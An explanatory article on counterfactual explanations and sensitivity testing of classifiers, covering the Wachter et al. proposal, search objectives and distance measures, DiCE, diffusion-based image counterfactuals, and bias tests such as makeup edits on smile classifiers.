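# Counterfactual explanations and sensitivity tests for classifiers: spurious features, group bias and the limits of the method

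## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is it for?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a model's input that would have changed its output. In the usual example, a bank uses a model to assess a loan application, refuses it, and tells the applicant that their annual income was £30,000 and that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such explanations to lawyers and computer scientists. Most later work on counterfactual explanations builds on that proposal.

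The bank's model is a classifier, a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse". Most classifiers turn the input into a score, which the system compares with a threshold. In the notation of *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), the system refuses an applicant x if the score f(x) is below the threshold τ, and a counterfactual is a minimally altered profile x* whose score reaches τ. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. If £45,000 is the lowest income at which this applicant would succeed, the boundary for someone with the same debts, age and credit record lies at £45,000. For someone with smaller debts, it may lie at a lower income. The original applicant may also be able to cross it by paying off a debt, with no change in income, so several counterfactual explanations of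 one refusal can be true together.

The lender chooses both the threshold and the score it applies to. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a lender may convert an estimated probability of default into an expected profit and apply the threshold to that. A fairly risky applicant can then get credit if the interest rate is high enough. So a refusal is not a prediction that the applicant will default, and the income of £45,000 depends on the lender's commercial choices as well as the model's estimate of risk.

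### Two directions of testing

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to one person's application that would have turned a refusal into an acceptance. To find it, the tester chooses the outcome and searches for an edit that produces it. In a sensitivity test, the tester instead chooses the edit, such as adding £5,000 to the income on every application or switching the recorded sex, and measures how the scores and decisions change. This shows how the classifier responds to one feature (any single item of the input, such as income or age) across many people.

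Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PRAXA*, analysed 134 papers on "what-if" software and found these two procedures under many names, including perturbation analysis, forward mapping, inverse modelling and goal seeking. In about 49% of the papers, people changed inputs and reran the model. In about 17%, they set a target for the output and had the software search for inputs that met it. Counterfactual explanations belong to this second group. Some software offers both procedures. The What-If Tool, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) built at Google and describe in *The What-If Tool*, lets a user ask how a higher age would affect a score and also what would have to change for a different outcome. It needs only a trained model and some data, not access to the model's internals.

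The two questions are easy to confuse, as a small experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. For each of five students, they then searched for the smallest change that would bring the predicted grade to the average. For the two black students, the search changed the exam score and also changed their race to white. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. A white student who read only their own explanation would have no hint that the network used race, although the black students' results show that it did. If the smallest change includes race, the prediction for that person depends on race, but a smallest change that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant. To find out whether race matters,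 a tester has to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter version of that second question in 2017, called counterfactual fairness. Their test supposes that the person had a different race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same, whereas Wachter and colleagues look for edits that change the decision. Changing one entry in a record is not enough for this test. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) explains that the tester needs a causal model of how the protected attribute affects everything else about the person, and that such models are hard to build accurately.

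### The 2017 proposal

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values while the rest stayed the same, it would have returned score p′. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" dates from a debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Much of the appeal of its approach is that an explanation doesn't have to describe the model's internal workings. Even the paper's small network for predicting law school grades has 941 adjustable weights, which nobody could usefully describe to a student. The approach also lets a company keep its model secret, which removes one of the standard objections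 to explaining automated decisions.

Wachter and colleagues gave such explanations three aims: to help a person understand why a decision was made, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what to change to get a better result next time. The loan statement can serve all three. The applicant learns that income was the obstacle. An applicant who actually earns £46,000 also learns that the bank has the wrong figure and that this error decided the case. If the recorded income is correct, the applicant knows what income to aim for. But these aims may require different statements, and they recommend giving several different counterfactuals because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter.

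The idea had a forerunner in document classification. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. It defined an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the page's class, when removing only some of them does not. For one page labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Wachter and colleagues called this the closest work to their own but thought it applied only to documents, because one can't delete a feature such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, called that a misreading. Deleting a word sets its count to zero, and one can likewise set an income to a reference value such as the population average, which gives explanations like "credit denied because annual income is below average". Using a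 fixed reference value shows the applicant which features mattered. Searching for the nearest successful value also shows how much those features would have had to change.

The word "counterfactual" comes from philosophy. On the account associated with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds in which A holds. Philosophers still dispute what makes one world closer than another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019), but anyone who writes a program to search for the smallest edit has to choose a measure of distance.

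### What the model does, and what happens in the world

A counterfactual explanation is a claim about a model. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a claim about a person's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, it is true that they would not have trusted the same stranger with a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, "with £45,000 you would have had the loan" can be true of a bank's model whether or not higher incomes make people repay.

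This restriction makes the claim unusually easy to check. Anyone with access to the classifier can rerun the application with a different income and see whether the decision changes. Learning whether a drug cured a patient, by contrast, requires a trial, because nobody can observe the same patient without the drug.

Problems arise when people act on the statement. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. (Recourse is what a person can do to obtain a better decision from a model.) This improves the prediction but not the applicant's ability to repay. The paper's mathematical model separates an action's effect on the features the lender sees from its effect on the true outcome. An action can change the features a lot without changing the outcome at all. If many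 applicants behave this way, the lender's model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice no longer works.

Applicants who honestly try to make the change a counterfactual describes face a different problem. The 2017 definition holds every other variable constant, but in practice the others seldom stay constant. A change in income, for example, also affects savings. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats an objection by Karimi and colleagues that a counterfactual shows applicants where they need to end up but not how to get there.

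Counterfactuals also differ from the more common kind of explanation, the feature-importance score, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. A toy example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. A system says yes when its score is at least 1, and computes the score from three features, each either 0 or 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

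With all three features at 1, the score is 22, so the answer is yes. SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added, gives A₁ and A₂ a weight of 6 each and A₃ a weight of 10. But A₃ has no effect on this decision, because setting it to 0 lowers the score to 2, which is still a yes. Setting only A₁ or only A₂ to 0 gives a score of 11, which is also a yes. Setting both to 0 lowers the score to 0 and changes the answer to no, so the pair A₁ and A₂ is the only counterfactual explanation.

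Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score corrects the mistake about A₃. But the resulting weights (a half, a half and zero) are the same as for a different system in which changing either A₁ or A₂ alone would flip the decision. Similarly, an applicant who learns that income and loan amount were "the two most important factors" cannot tell whether changing one would be enough, or whether even changing both would. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues say, this is not a flaw in importance scores, which their inventors designed to explain a model's output rather than a decision.

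### Who wants what from the test

Developers mostly want to find faults. One common fault is reliance on a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. The word "welcome" in the web page example may be one. Martens and Provost traced it to adult sites whose first page welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, but a primary school's home page may welcome visitors too. A single explanation revealed the word, but to measure how much harm it does, a developer would run a sensitivity test, deleting the word from many pages and counting the changed decisions. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) said this kind of probing resembles how data scientists already debug their models, though counterfactual questions ranked low among the needs they raised.

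An auditor has to judge the classifier as a whole, and one person's explanation gives little evidence for that. It makes more sense to compare slices, which are subsets of the test data that share an attribute, such as all loan applicants under 25. This can reveal patterns that no individual case would show, but the auditor has to compare the types of error as well as the number. Wexler and colleagues warn that a model can be highly accurate on a group and still wrongly accept many more people than it wrongly refuses, or the reverse. Wachter and colleagues advocate counterfactuals, but they thought large-scale statistical analysis was more likely to find systematic bias.

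A refused applicant may want to succeed with the next application or to have the past decision revoked. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first aim recourse and the second contesting. For recourse, the explanation needs to cite features that the person can change. To contest a decision as discriminatory, the person needs an explanation that cites features the bank or employer should not have used, such as race, sex or age, most of which nobody can change at will. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes, which is a difficulty for the 2017 proposal.

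Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change reports only the experience, although Kenji needs the fact about race for a complaint. He cannot ask for every such fact, because there are too many combinations of changes. For example, a model might reject a woman who is not white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex is changed, and accept her if both are changed. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test a limited number of their own edits on the model. Kenji could then change only his race on the form and see whether the decision changes.

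## How is the smallest change that flips a prediction found?

Wachter and colleagues search for a counterfactual by holding the model's weights fixed and adjusting a single input until the prediction matches the outcome they want. This is close to training a classifier in reverse, since training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the known labels. They found that any algorithm able to train the model seemed to work equally well for the search.

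### The 2017 objective

Let x be an applicant's record, f the trained model, x′ the edited record and y′ the score it should reach. The search picks the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the new score and the target, and the second is the distance between the edited record and the original. The number λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. Closing the gap requires editing the record, which raises the distance above zero.

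A model with one feature shows why λ has to grow. Suppose the score rises by one unit for each unit of the feature, the target is 10 units above the current score, and d is the square of the change. The program then minimizes λ(10 − δ)² + δ², where δ is the change, and the minimum is at δ = 10λ/(1 + λ). The best change is 5 when λ is 1, 9 when λ is 9, and 9.9 when λ is 99. So the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

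For a neural network, the program searches by gradient descent because no formula gives the answer directly. It works out how a small change in each feature would affect the total, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small step raises the total although a lower one exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random records and report the best result. The other end points are often valid too and can serve as alternative explanations, so whoever runs the search can choose among them.

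This search uses the model's gradients, although the applicant never sees the inside of the model. Someone who can only submit records and read the predictions therefore needs a different method.

### What counts as a small change

The results for the law-school network depend heavily on d. The 2017 version of Wachter and colleagues' paper has tables for four students, all with the race code 0. The March 2018 version has five different students, two of them black. In both, the target is a predicted grade of 0, the average, so the search has to lower the prediction for students above it.

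In the 2017 version, Wachter and colleagues first used ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. For a student with an entrance exam score of 30.5 and an earlier grade average of 3.3, the search returned an exam score of 30.7, a grade average of 3.7 and a race of −0.65. For another student, it returned a race of 2.02. The data codes race as either 0 or 1, but nothing in the formula restricts the search to those values. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This made the race values valid but the grade averages less realistic. The first student now needed a grade average of 4.4, above the top of the usual four-point scale, and one student's average dropped from 3.9 to 1.2.

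The problem comes from the units. Exam scores in the two sets of tables run from about 18 to 48 and grade averages from 2.4 to 3.9, but Euclidean distance treats a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point. Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation corrects this. The first student's counterfactual became an exam score of 33.0 with the same grade average as before. Across the four students, the exam score changed by 1.9 to 3.7 points, and only one grade average changed, by 0.1.

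The March 2018 version instead divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. A few extreme values have little influence on it. With this scaling, and with absolute changes in place of squared ones, no grade average changed. But some of the exam changes were large. They ranged from 5 to almost 17 points, and one student had to go from 18.3 to 34.9. In this version, the search also switched the race of the two black students. The 2017 version had described the effects of race as relatively small, based on four students who all had the same race code.

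### Why absolute changes leave most features alone

The L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. Suppose that, after rescaling, a score rises by 3 for each unit of one feature and by 2 for each unit of another, and it has to rise by 6 to flip the prediction. Changing only the first feature takes 2 units, and changing only the second takes 3. Any mixture of the two has an L1 distance between 2 and 3, so the smallest edit changes only the first feature.

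Under Euclidean distance, the smallest edit instead changes the first feature by about 1.38 and the second by about 0.92. Its length is 1.66, compared with 2 for changing the first feature alone. Because Euclidean distance squares each change, adding to a large change increases the distance more than adding the same amount to a small one, so the search spreads the change across both features.

Wachter and colleagues used L1 for a second network, which estimated diabetes risk, and kept every value within the range found in the training data. For two of the three women they report, the explanation changed only the insulin level, and for the third it changed insulin and blood glucose. One of the first two would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3.

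### Using a real record instead

The What-If Tool, by Wexler and colleagues, searches a dataset for the nearest record with a different prediction, instead of solving an optimisation problem. For a number such as age, the distance is the difference divided by the standard deviation. For a category such as occupation, the distance is zero if the two records match, and otherwise the probability that two random records would share a value. If 90% of people have one value and 10% have another, a mismatch adds 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 to the distance, whereas with an even split it adds 0.5. The tool sums these distances, as in L1, unless the user chooses the Euclidean version.

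Wexler and colleagues give an example from US census data, using a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had reported a capital gain of $3,411 and received a score of 0.336, which counts as low income. The nearest person with the opposite prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of $0. The lower gain seems odd for someone predicted to earn more, and when Wexler and colleagues raised the first person's gain to $20,000 by hand, the score rose to 0.991. Plotting the score against the gain showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with low income, but not large gains or the zero that 90% of people in the data report.

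A real record cannot have an impossible value such as a race of 2.02, and finding such a record requires only the classifier's predictions. But the result depends on who is in the dataset, which had 500 people in this demonstration. The nearest record with a different prediction may also differ in more ways than the flip requires. Here three features differed, and the comparison alone does not show which of them mattered.

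### Several answers at once

In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) search for a set of counterfactuals at once. Their software, DiCE, keeps the structure of the 2017 objective but makes three changes.

If the loss is the squared gap between the score and a target of 1, the search keeps pushing the score towards 1 long after the decision has flipped, which makes the edit larger than necessary. DiCE instead uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold (a probability of about 0.73 when the threshold is 0.5). After that, the search only has to minimise the distance from the original input.

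The second is the treatment of categories. Distance for numerical features is the L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation, while each changed category counts as 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance between categories on how common each value is, as the What-If Tool does, but frequency is a poor guide to how hard a change is to make, since a degree is hard to obtain even if many people have one.

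The third is a reward for diversity. For each pair of counterfactuals, DiCE computes k = 1/(1 + distance), which is 1 for identical records and shrinks as they move apart. It puts these values in a matrix and takes the determinant, which for two counterfactuals is 1 − k². The reward is therefore 0 for two identical counterfactuals and 0.75 for two at a distance of 1, and it approaches 1 as the distance grows. The objective is the average hinge loss plus the weighted average distance, minus the weighted diversity reward. Gradient descent then adjusts all the counterfactuals at the same time, starting from random points, for at most 5,000 steps.

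DiCE also has a simpler mode that draws each new feature value independently at random. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out that DiCE's answers change more features when the user requests several.

### Keeping the search to possible people

None of this prevents a counterfactual from suggesting that an applicant become younger. The simplest remedy is to let the user list the features that may change or set a range for each. DiCE accepts both. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) discusses age as a borderline case. Age can rise, so a rule might permit increases only. But few applicants can wait years for a loan, so a designer may prefer to keep age fixed.

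Rules for single features don't exclude impossible combinations. A counterfactual can keep every feature within its allowed range but require a person to earn a higher degree while becoming younger. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such answers afterwards with rules about cause and effect. Other methods fit a statistical model to the records in the target class and steer the search towards regions where, according to the model, such records are common. A loan applicant who follows the resulting advice should then resemble people who repaid.

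Altmeyer and colleagues alter the classifier itself. They generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when these look unlike real members of the target class. This reduced the implausibility of the resulting explanations by up to 90%. The method is useful to a developer, but an auditor has to explain the classifier already in use.

### Four criteria that conflict

Researchers judge these methods mainly by four criteria. Validity is the share of inputs for which the method finds an edit that produces the target prediction. Proximity is the distance between the edited record and the original, and sparsity is the number or share of features that differ. Plausibility is how well the edited record fits the real data. *RecourseBench* (2026) measures plausibility as the average distance to the nearest training records, while *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses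 the record's likelihood under a model of the data.

The first law-school student shows how the criteria conflict. With race held at 0, Wachter and colleagues obtained two valid answers:

| | Exam score | Grade average | Euclidean distance from the original | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Search without rescaling | 31.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Search with rescaling | 33.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1 |

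The first answer is nearer in raw units, but it describes a student with an impossible grade average. The second is sparser and plausible but almost twice as far away. Rescaling resolves this case by changing how distance is measured, but plausibility and proximity can still conflict under better distance measures. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) compares methods on heart recordings. An older method, M-CELS, flipped 97% of the predictions with an average L1 change of 0.245. The paper's own method flipped all of them and scored better on both measures of plausibility, but its changes were about six times as large. *PAR* (2026) reports the same tension across methods on three tabular datasets. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) tested eight algorithms on 140 datasets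 and found that more diverse answers tended to be less plausible, especially where features depend strongly on one another.

Published scores therefore need careful reading. *FlowCF* (2026) averages proximity and sparsity only over the edits that succeed, so a method that fails on hard cases can appear to make smaller changes. Earlier studies differed enough in their data splits, classifiers and definitions to make rankings unstable, so Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under identical conditions. Most of the methods that explain individual cases achieved perfect validity and can be told apart only by the other three criteria.

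### Why the search fails on images

For photographs, minimising the 2017 objective usually produces a change that nobody can see. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and changing one by a full unit shifts the classifier's score by 0.01 on average. Changing every number by 0.01, each in the direction that helps, then shifts the score by almost 5, which is enough to flip many predictions. By Euclidean distance, this edit is no larger than changing five of the numbers from 0 to 1. Adding a smile to a face changes thousands of pixels substantially, so a search for the nearest flip will not return it.

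Security researchers call such images adversarial examples and look for them in order to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues called one standard definition of an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Altmeyer and colleagues cite Freiesleben's distinction, in which adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the classifier gets wrong. If a face is still plainly unsmiling but the prediction changes to "smiling", the edit has exposed a weakness of the classifier without showing what normally leads it to predict "smiling".

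Sparsity alone does not solve this, because changes to a few pixels may also be meaningless. Training the classifier to resist adversarial changes makes its counterfactuals more meaningful, but *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that such classifiers are often much less accurate. Most recent work therefore leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts the search with a generative model, which produces realistic new images.

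### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

The usual choice is a diffusion model. Its developers add random noise to training images in many small steps and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a realistic image appears. To edit a photograph, a program adds only some of the noise, which erases detail but keeps the overall layout, and then removes it while steering the result towards the target class.

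The steering follows from Bayes' rule. For an image x and a target class y,

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to alter the pixels so that the quantity rises fastest. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which leads towards realistic images. The classifier supplies the second, which leads towards the target prediction. An invisible pattern of pixel changes would satisfy the classifier, but the diffusion model tends to remove it along with the rest of the noise.

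The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradients are unreliable on the noisy, half-finished ones. DiME, an early method, runs a separate denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean estimate. This takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual, according to Oueslati and colleagues. FastDiME replaces it with a rough one-step estimate. ACE starts with an adversarial search, then uses the diffusion model to turn the result into a visible change. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions may change.

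*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the amount of noise constant. Its program mixes the photograph with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40. In each round, a second network predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step. The program uses the classifier's gradients on the clean image to find the most influential pixels (the top 5% for smiles in one dataset). It adjusts the noisy version only around those pixels and restores the rest of the visible image from the original. It stops when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85, or after 15 rounds.

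Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding or removing smiles in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. In the table below, FID is a statistical comparison of the edited images with real ones, and lower values mean greater realism. The third column measures changes to attributes other than the smile. RCSB, another diffusion method, confines edits to selected regions.

| Method | FID | Unintended changes | Predictions flipped |
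|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.10 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE (L1 version) | 3.21 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 1.22 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

On a smaller version of the portraits, FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. That excludes the 8.5 to 20.4 hours spent training the clean-image network for each dataset. Much of the gain in realism comes from stopping early. When Zeng and colleagues let the program continue past the flip, FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47. Halving the amount of noise reduced the share of flipped predictions to 87.3%, and doubling it raised FID to 12.6.

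Adversarial examples also flip predictions, so a high share of flipped predictions does not show that the edits are meaningful. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) propose counting an edit only if it also flips the prediction of a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. A pattern tuned to the weights of one network should not change the prediction of the other.

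*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) applied this count to artificial images whose class depends on the brightness of a small square. DiME's edits passed for 8% of the images, FastDiME's for 7% and ACE's for 1%. A slower method called SCE reached 92%, and the paper's own method, which moves an image along one chosen attribute at a time, reached 82%. The low figures may reflect edits that flipped neither classifier as well as edits that fooled only the first. The check can also wrongly pass an invisible change that happens to fool both classifiers.

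## How is a classifier's sensitivity to one chosen feature measured?

A sensitivity test can show whether a smile classifier responds to makeup, which a search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's output would not. The tester adds makeup to many faces and leaves everything else unchanged. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) ran this test with a generative model in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, where the main difficulty was keeping everything else unchanged.

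### Adding makeup to a generated face

The classifier was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling, heavy makeup and youth. It outputs the probability that a face is smiling and predicts "smiling" when that probability is 0.5 or above.

Denton and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to make the faces. One of its two networks generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator G turns a code z, a list of 128 numbers, into a face, so a random code produces a random face.

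The next step was to find the change to a code that adds makeup. A further network, trained to recover the code behind an image, estimated codes for 800 photographs with heavy makeup and 800 without. A linear classifier learned to separate the two groups of codes. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of codes, and the direction perpendicular to that surface, d, points from "no makeup" to "makeup". Adding d to a face's code adds makeup, and subtracting it removes makeup. The same procedure finds a direction for youth, beards or any other labelled attribute.

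### Scores and flips

The smile classifier f scores each generated face before and after the edit. Score sensitivity is the average difference:

S(d) = mean of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

A value of 0.05 means that makeup raises the predicted probability of a smile by five percentage points on average. Unlike a comparison of error rates by group, the calculation does not need correct labels for the faces. But someone still has to judge which features should affect the score, such as the shape of the mouth, and which should not, such as hair colour.

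Classification sensitivity is the same average with the predicted class, 0 or 1, in place of the score. Denton and colleagues' formula gives the share of faces that flip to "smiling" minus the share that flip to "not smiling", although they describe the result as the likelihood of a flip. Because opposite flips cancel, they also report the share of "not smiling" faces that become "smiling" and the share of "smiling" faces that become "not smiling".

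Ten invented faces show why the separate rates matter.

| Face | Score before | Score after | Change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 | – |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.52 | +0.10 | to "smiling" |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | to "smiling" |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | – |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | – |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 | to "not smiling" |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.10 | to "not smiling" |
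| 9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | – |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 | – |

Score sensitivity and classification sensitivity are both zero here, although the edit changed every score and flipped four of the ten predictions. It flipped two of the five "not smiling" predictions and two of the five "smiling" ones, so both flip rates are 40%. The mean absolute change, which ignores the signs, is 0.10. Denton and colleagues mention this measure in a footnote but prefer the signed mean because they are looking for systematic bias. Because absolute changes can't be negative, random variation in the scores also raises their mean. The result is therefore hard to interpret until the tester knows how much an irrelevant edit would change the same scores.

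Real data can show the same gap between the two kinds of average. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced a pronoun in each of 1,000 Reddit comments with the names of controversial public figures and scored the results with a toxicity classifier. Individual names changed the average score only slightly, from a decrease of almost 0.02 to an increase of just over 0.03. But within a typical comment, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names were 0.107 apart. Among comments that the classifier labelled toxic in at least one version, with the pronoun or with the name, roughly 10% to 40% were labelled toxic in only one, depending on the threshold.

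### What moved the smile score

Editing images along the directions for youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy makeup changed the smile classifier's score, although the mouths looked almost the same before and after. The change in score was roughly proportional to the size of the edit.

Denton and colleagues then repeated the analysis on faces whose original scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. Both the effects and the differences between attributes were larger. One likely reason is that such classifiers usually convert an unbounded number (the log-odds) into a probability, and the same change in log-odds moves a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. For example, adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but one of 0.95 only to 0.97. Predictions near the threshold also flip with a smaller change in score.

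For the same reason, a real effect may cause hardly any flips. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether short biographies described professors or nurses, then swapped the gendered words. Changing the words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the share of answers that flipped was just 0.7 percentage points higher after the swap than after a plain paraphrase, because most scores were far from the threshold.

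The classifier might also behave erratically on generated faces. To check this, Denton and colleagues took pairs of generated faces that it had classed as smiling and generated new faces from codes on the line between each pair's codes. The classifier classed 98% of the new faces as smiling, and the result for "not smiling" was the same. So the flips probably don't come from the classifier changing its prediction at random between similar faces. But this check does not test whether the makeup edit changes only makeup.

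### When the makeup edit also changes the hair

The edit meant to change only makeup often altered the style or colour of the hair too, and sometimes changed its length or added or removed a beard. These features are correlated with makeup in celebrity photographs, so a direction that separates faces with makeup from faces without it also captures differences in hair and beards. If the smile score rises, the cause may be the makeup, the hair or both. The classifier is still responding to something irrelevant, but the tester may be blaming the wrong feature. A change to the mouth would be worse, because the face's smile might have changed too and the new score might be correct.

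Making a face look older may also turn the hair grey or remove it, which Denton and colleagues consider an appropriate part of the edit. Their main precaution against unwanted side effects was to choose labelled photographs in which smiles were equally common with and without makeup. This helps keep smiling out of the makeup direction. They also balanced the dataset's "male" label, but the hair still changed.

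Another remedy is to correct the direction. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) found that adding glasses to a face also changed its apparent age and gender, so it subtracted the part of the glasses direction that overlapped with those attributes. Suppose codes have only two numbers, the glasses direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the age direction is (0, 1). The overlap is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 times the age direction leaves (0.8, 0), which has no component along age. This works only for attributes that someone has labelled.

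Newer editors, which follow written instructions, have the same problem. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three of them 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor. No instruction mentioned skin tone, but the editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of the 5,040 results. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. A tester who used such images to compare how a classifier responds to a doctor's coat on different groups would be making different edits to each group.

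An editor may also fail to make the edit. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces with an editor trained on CelebA, where bearded women are rare. The editor mostly left the faces unchanged, and only about 1% of the predictions flipped. A smile classifier tested on those images would appear insensitive to beards even if it had learned to rely on them.

### Human raters

Denton and colleagues inspected their edits by eye and left a larger study with human raters for later. They proposed measuring perception the same way as the score, by asking people how much a feature such as hair seems to differ between the two images and averaging the answers.

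Such a check can reject most edits. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited the sex-related features of 720 CelebA faces, and only 230 of the pairs of original and edited images were approved by at least three of five raters. Five other people then found that 96.5% of the surviving edits had changed what they should, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of cases on average. However, the edits tended to remove makeup, and raters were told not to reject a pair for that alone, so a classifier that responds to makeup could appear to respond to sex.

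Raters also make mistakes, so the test needs some unedited pairs for comparison. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) showed four clinically trained readers pairs of retinal scans and asked whether both came from the same eye. A quarter of the pairs were unedited. With two editing methods, the readers did about as well as on the unedited pairs. With the third, at the settings that gave the best realism and editing success, they more often thought the scans came from different eyes.

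### Control edits

A control edit is one that should have no effect on the prediction. The simplest control edit sets an attribute to the value it already has. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives from the theory of causation that this null edit should leave the image unchanged. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies the idea by converting a photograph to noise and back without editing it. If a classifier's score then changes, the conversion caused the change. The smile test avoids this error because the generator produces both faces in a pair, but this also means it never tests the classifier on a real photograph.

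The same method works for text. Language models often make unrequested corrections when they rewrite a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) cancel the effect of these corrections by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites. They tested the method on a reward model, which scores the quality of a response. One film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the reward model scores opening consonants higher. But when the language model rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the correct estimate of the opening letter's effect. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended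 change in both directions, and that these add to the score independently of the feature under test.

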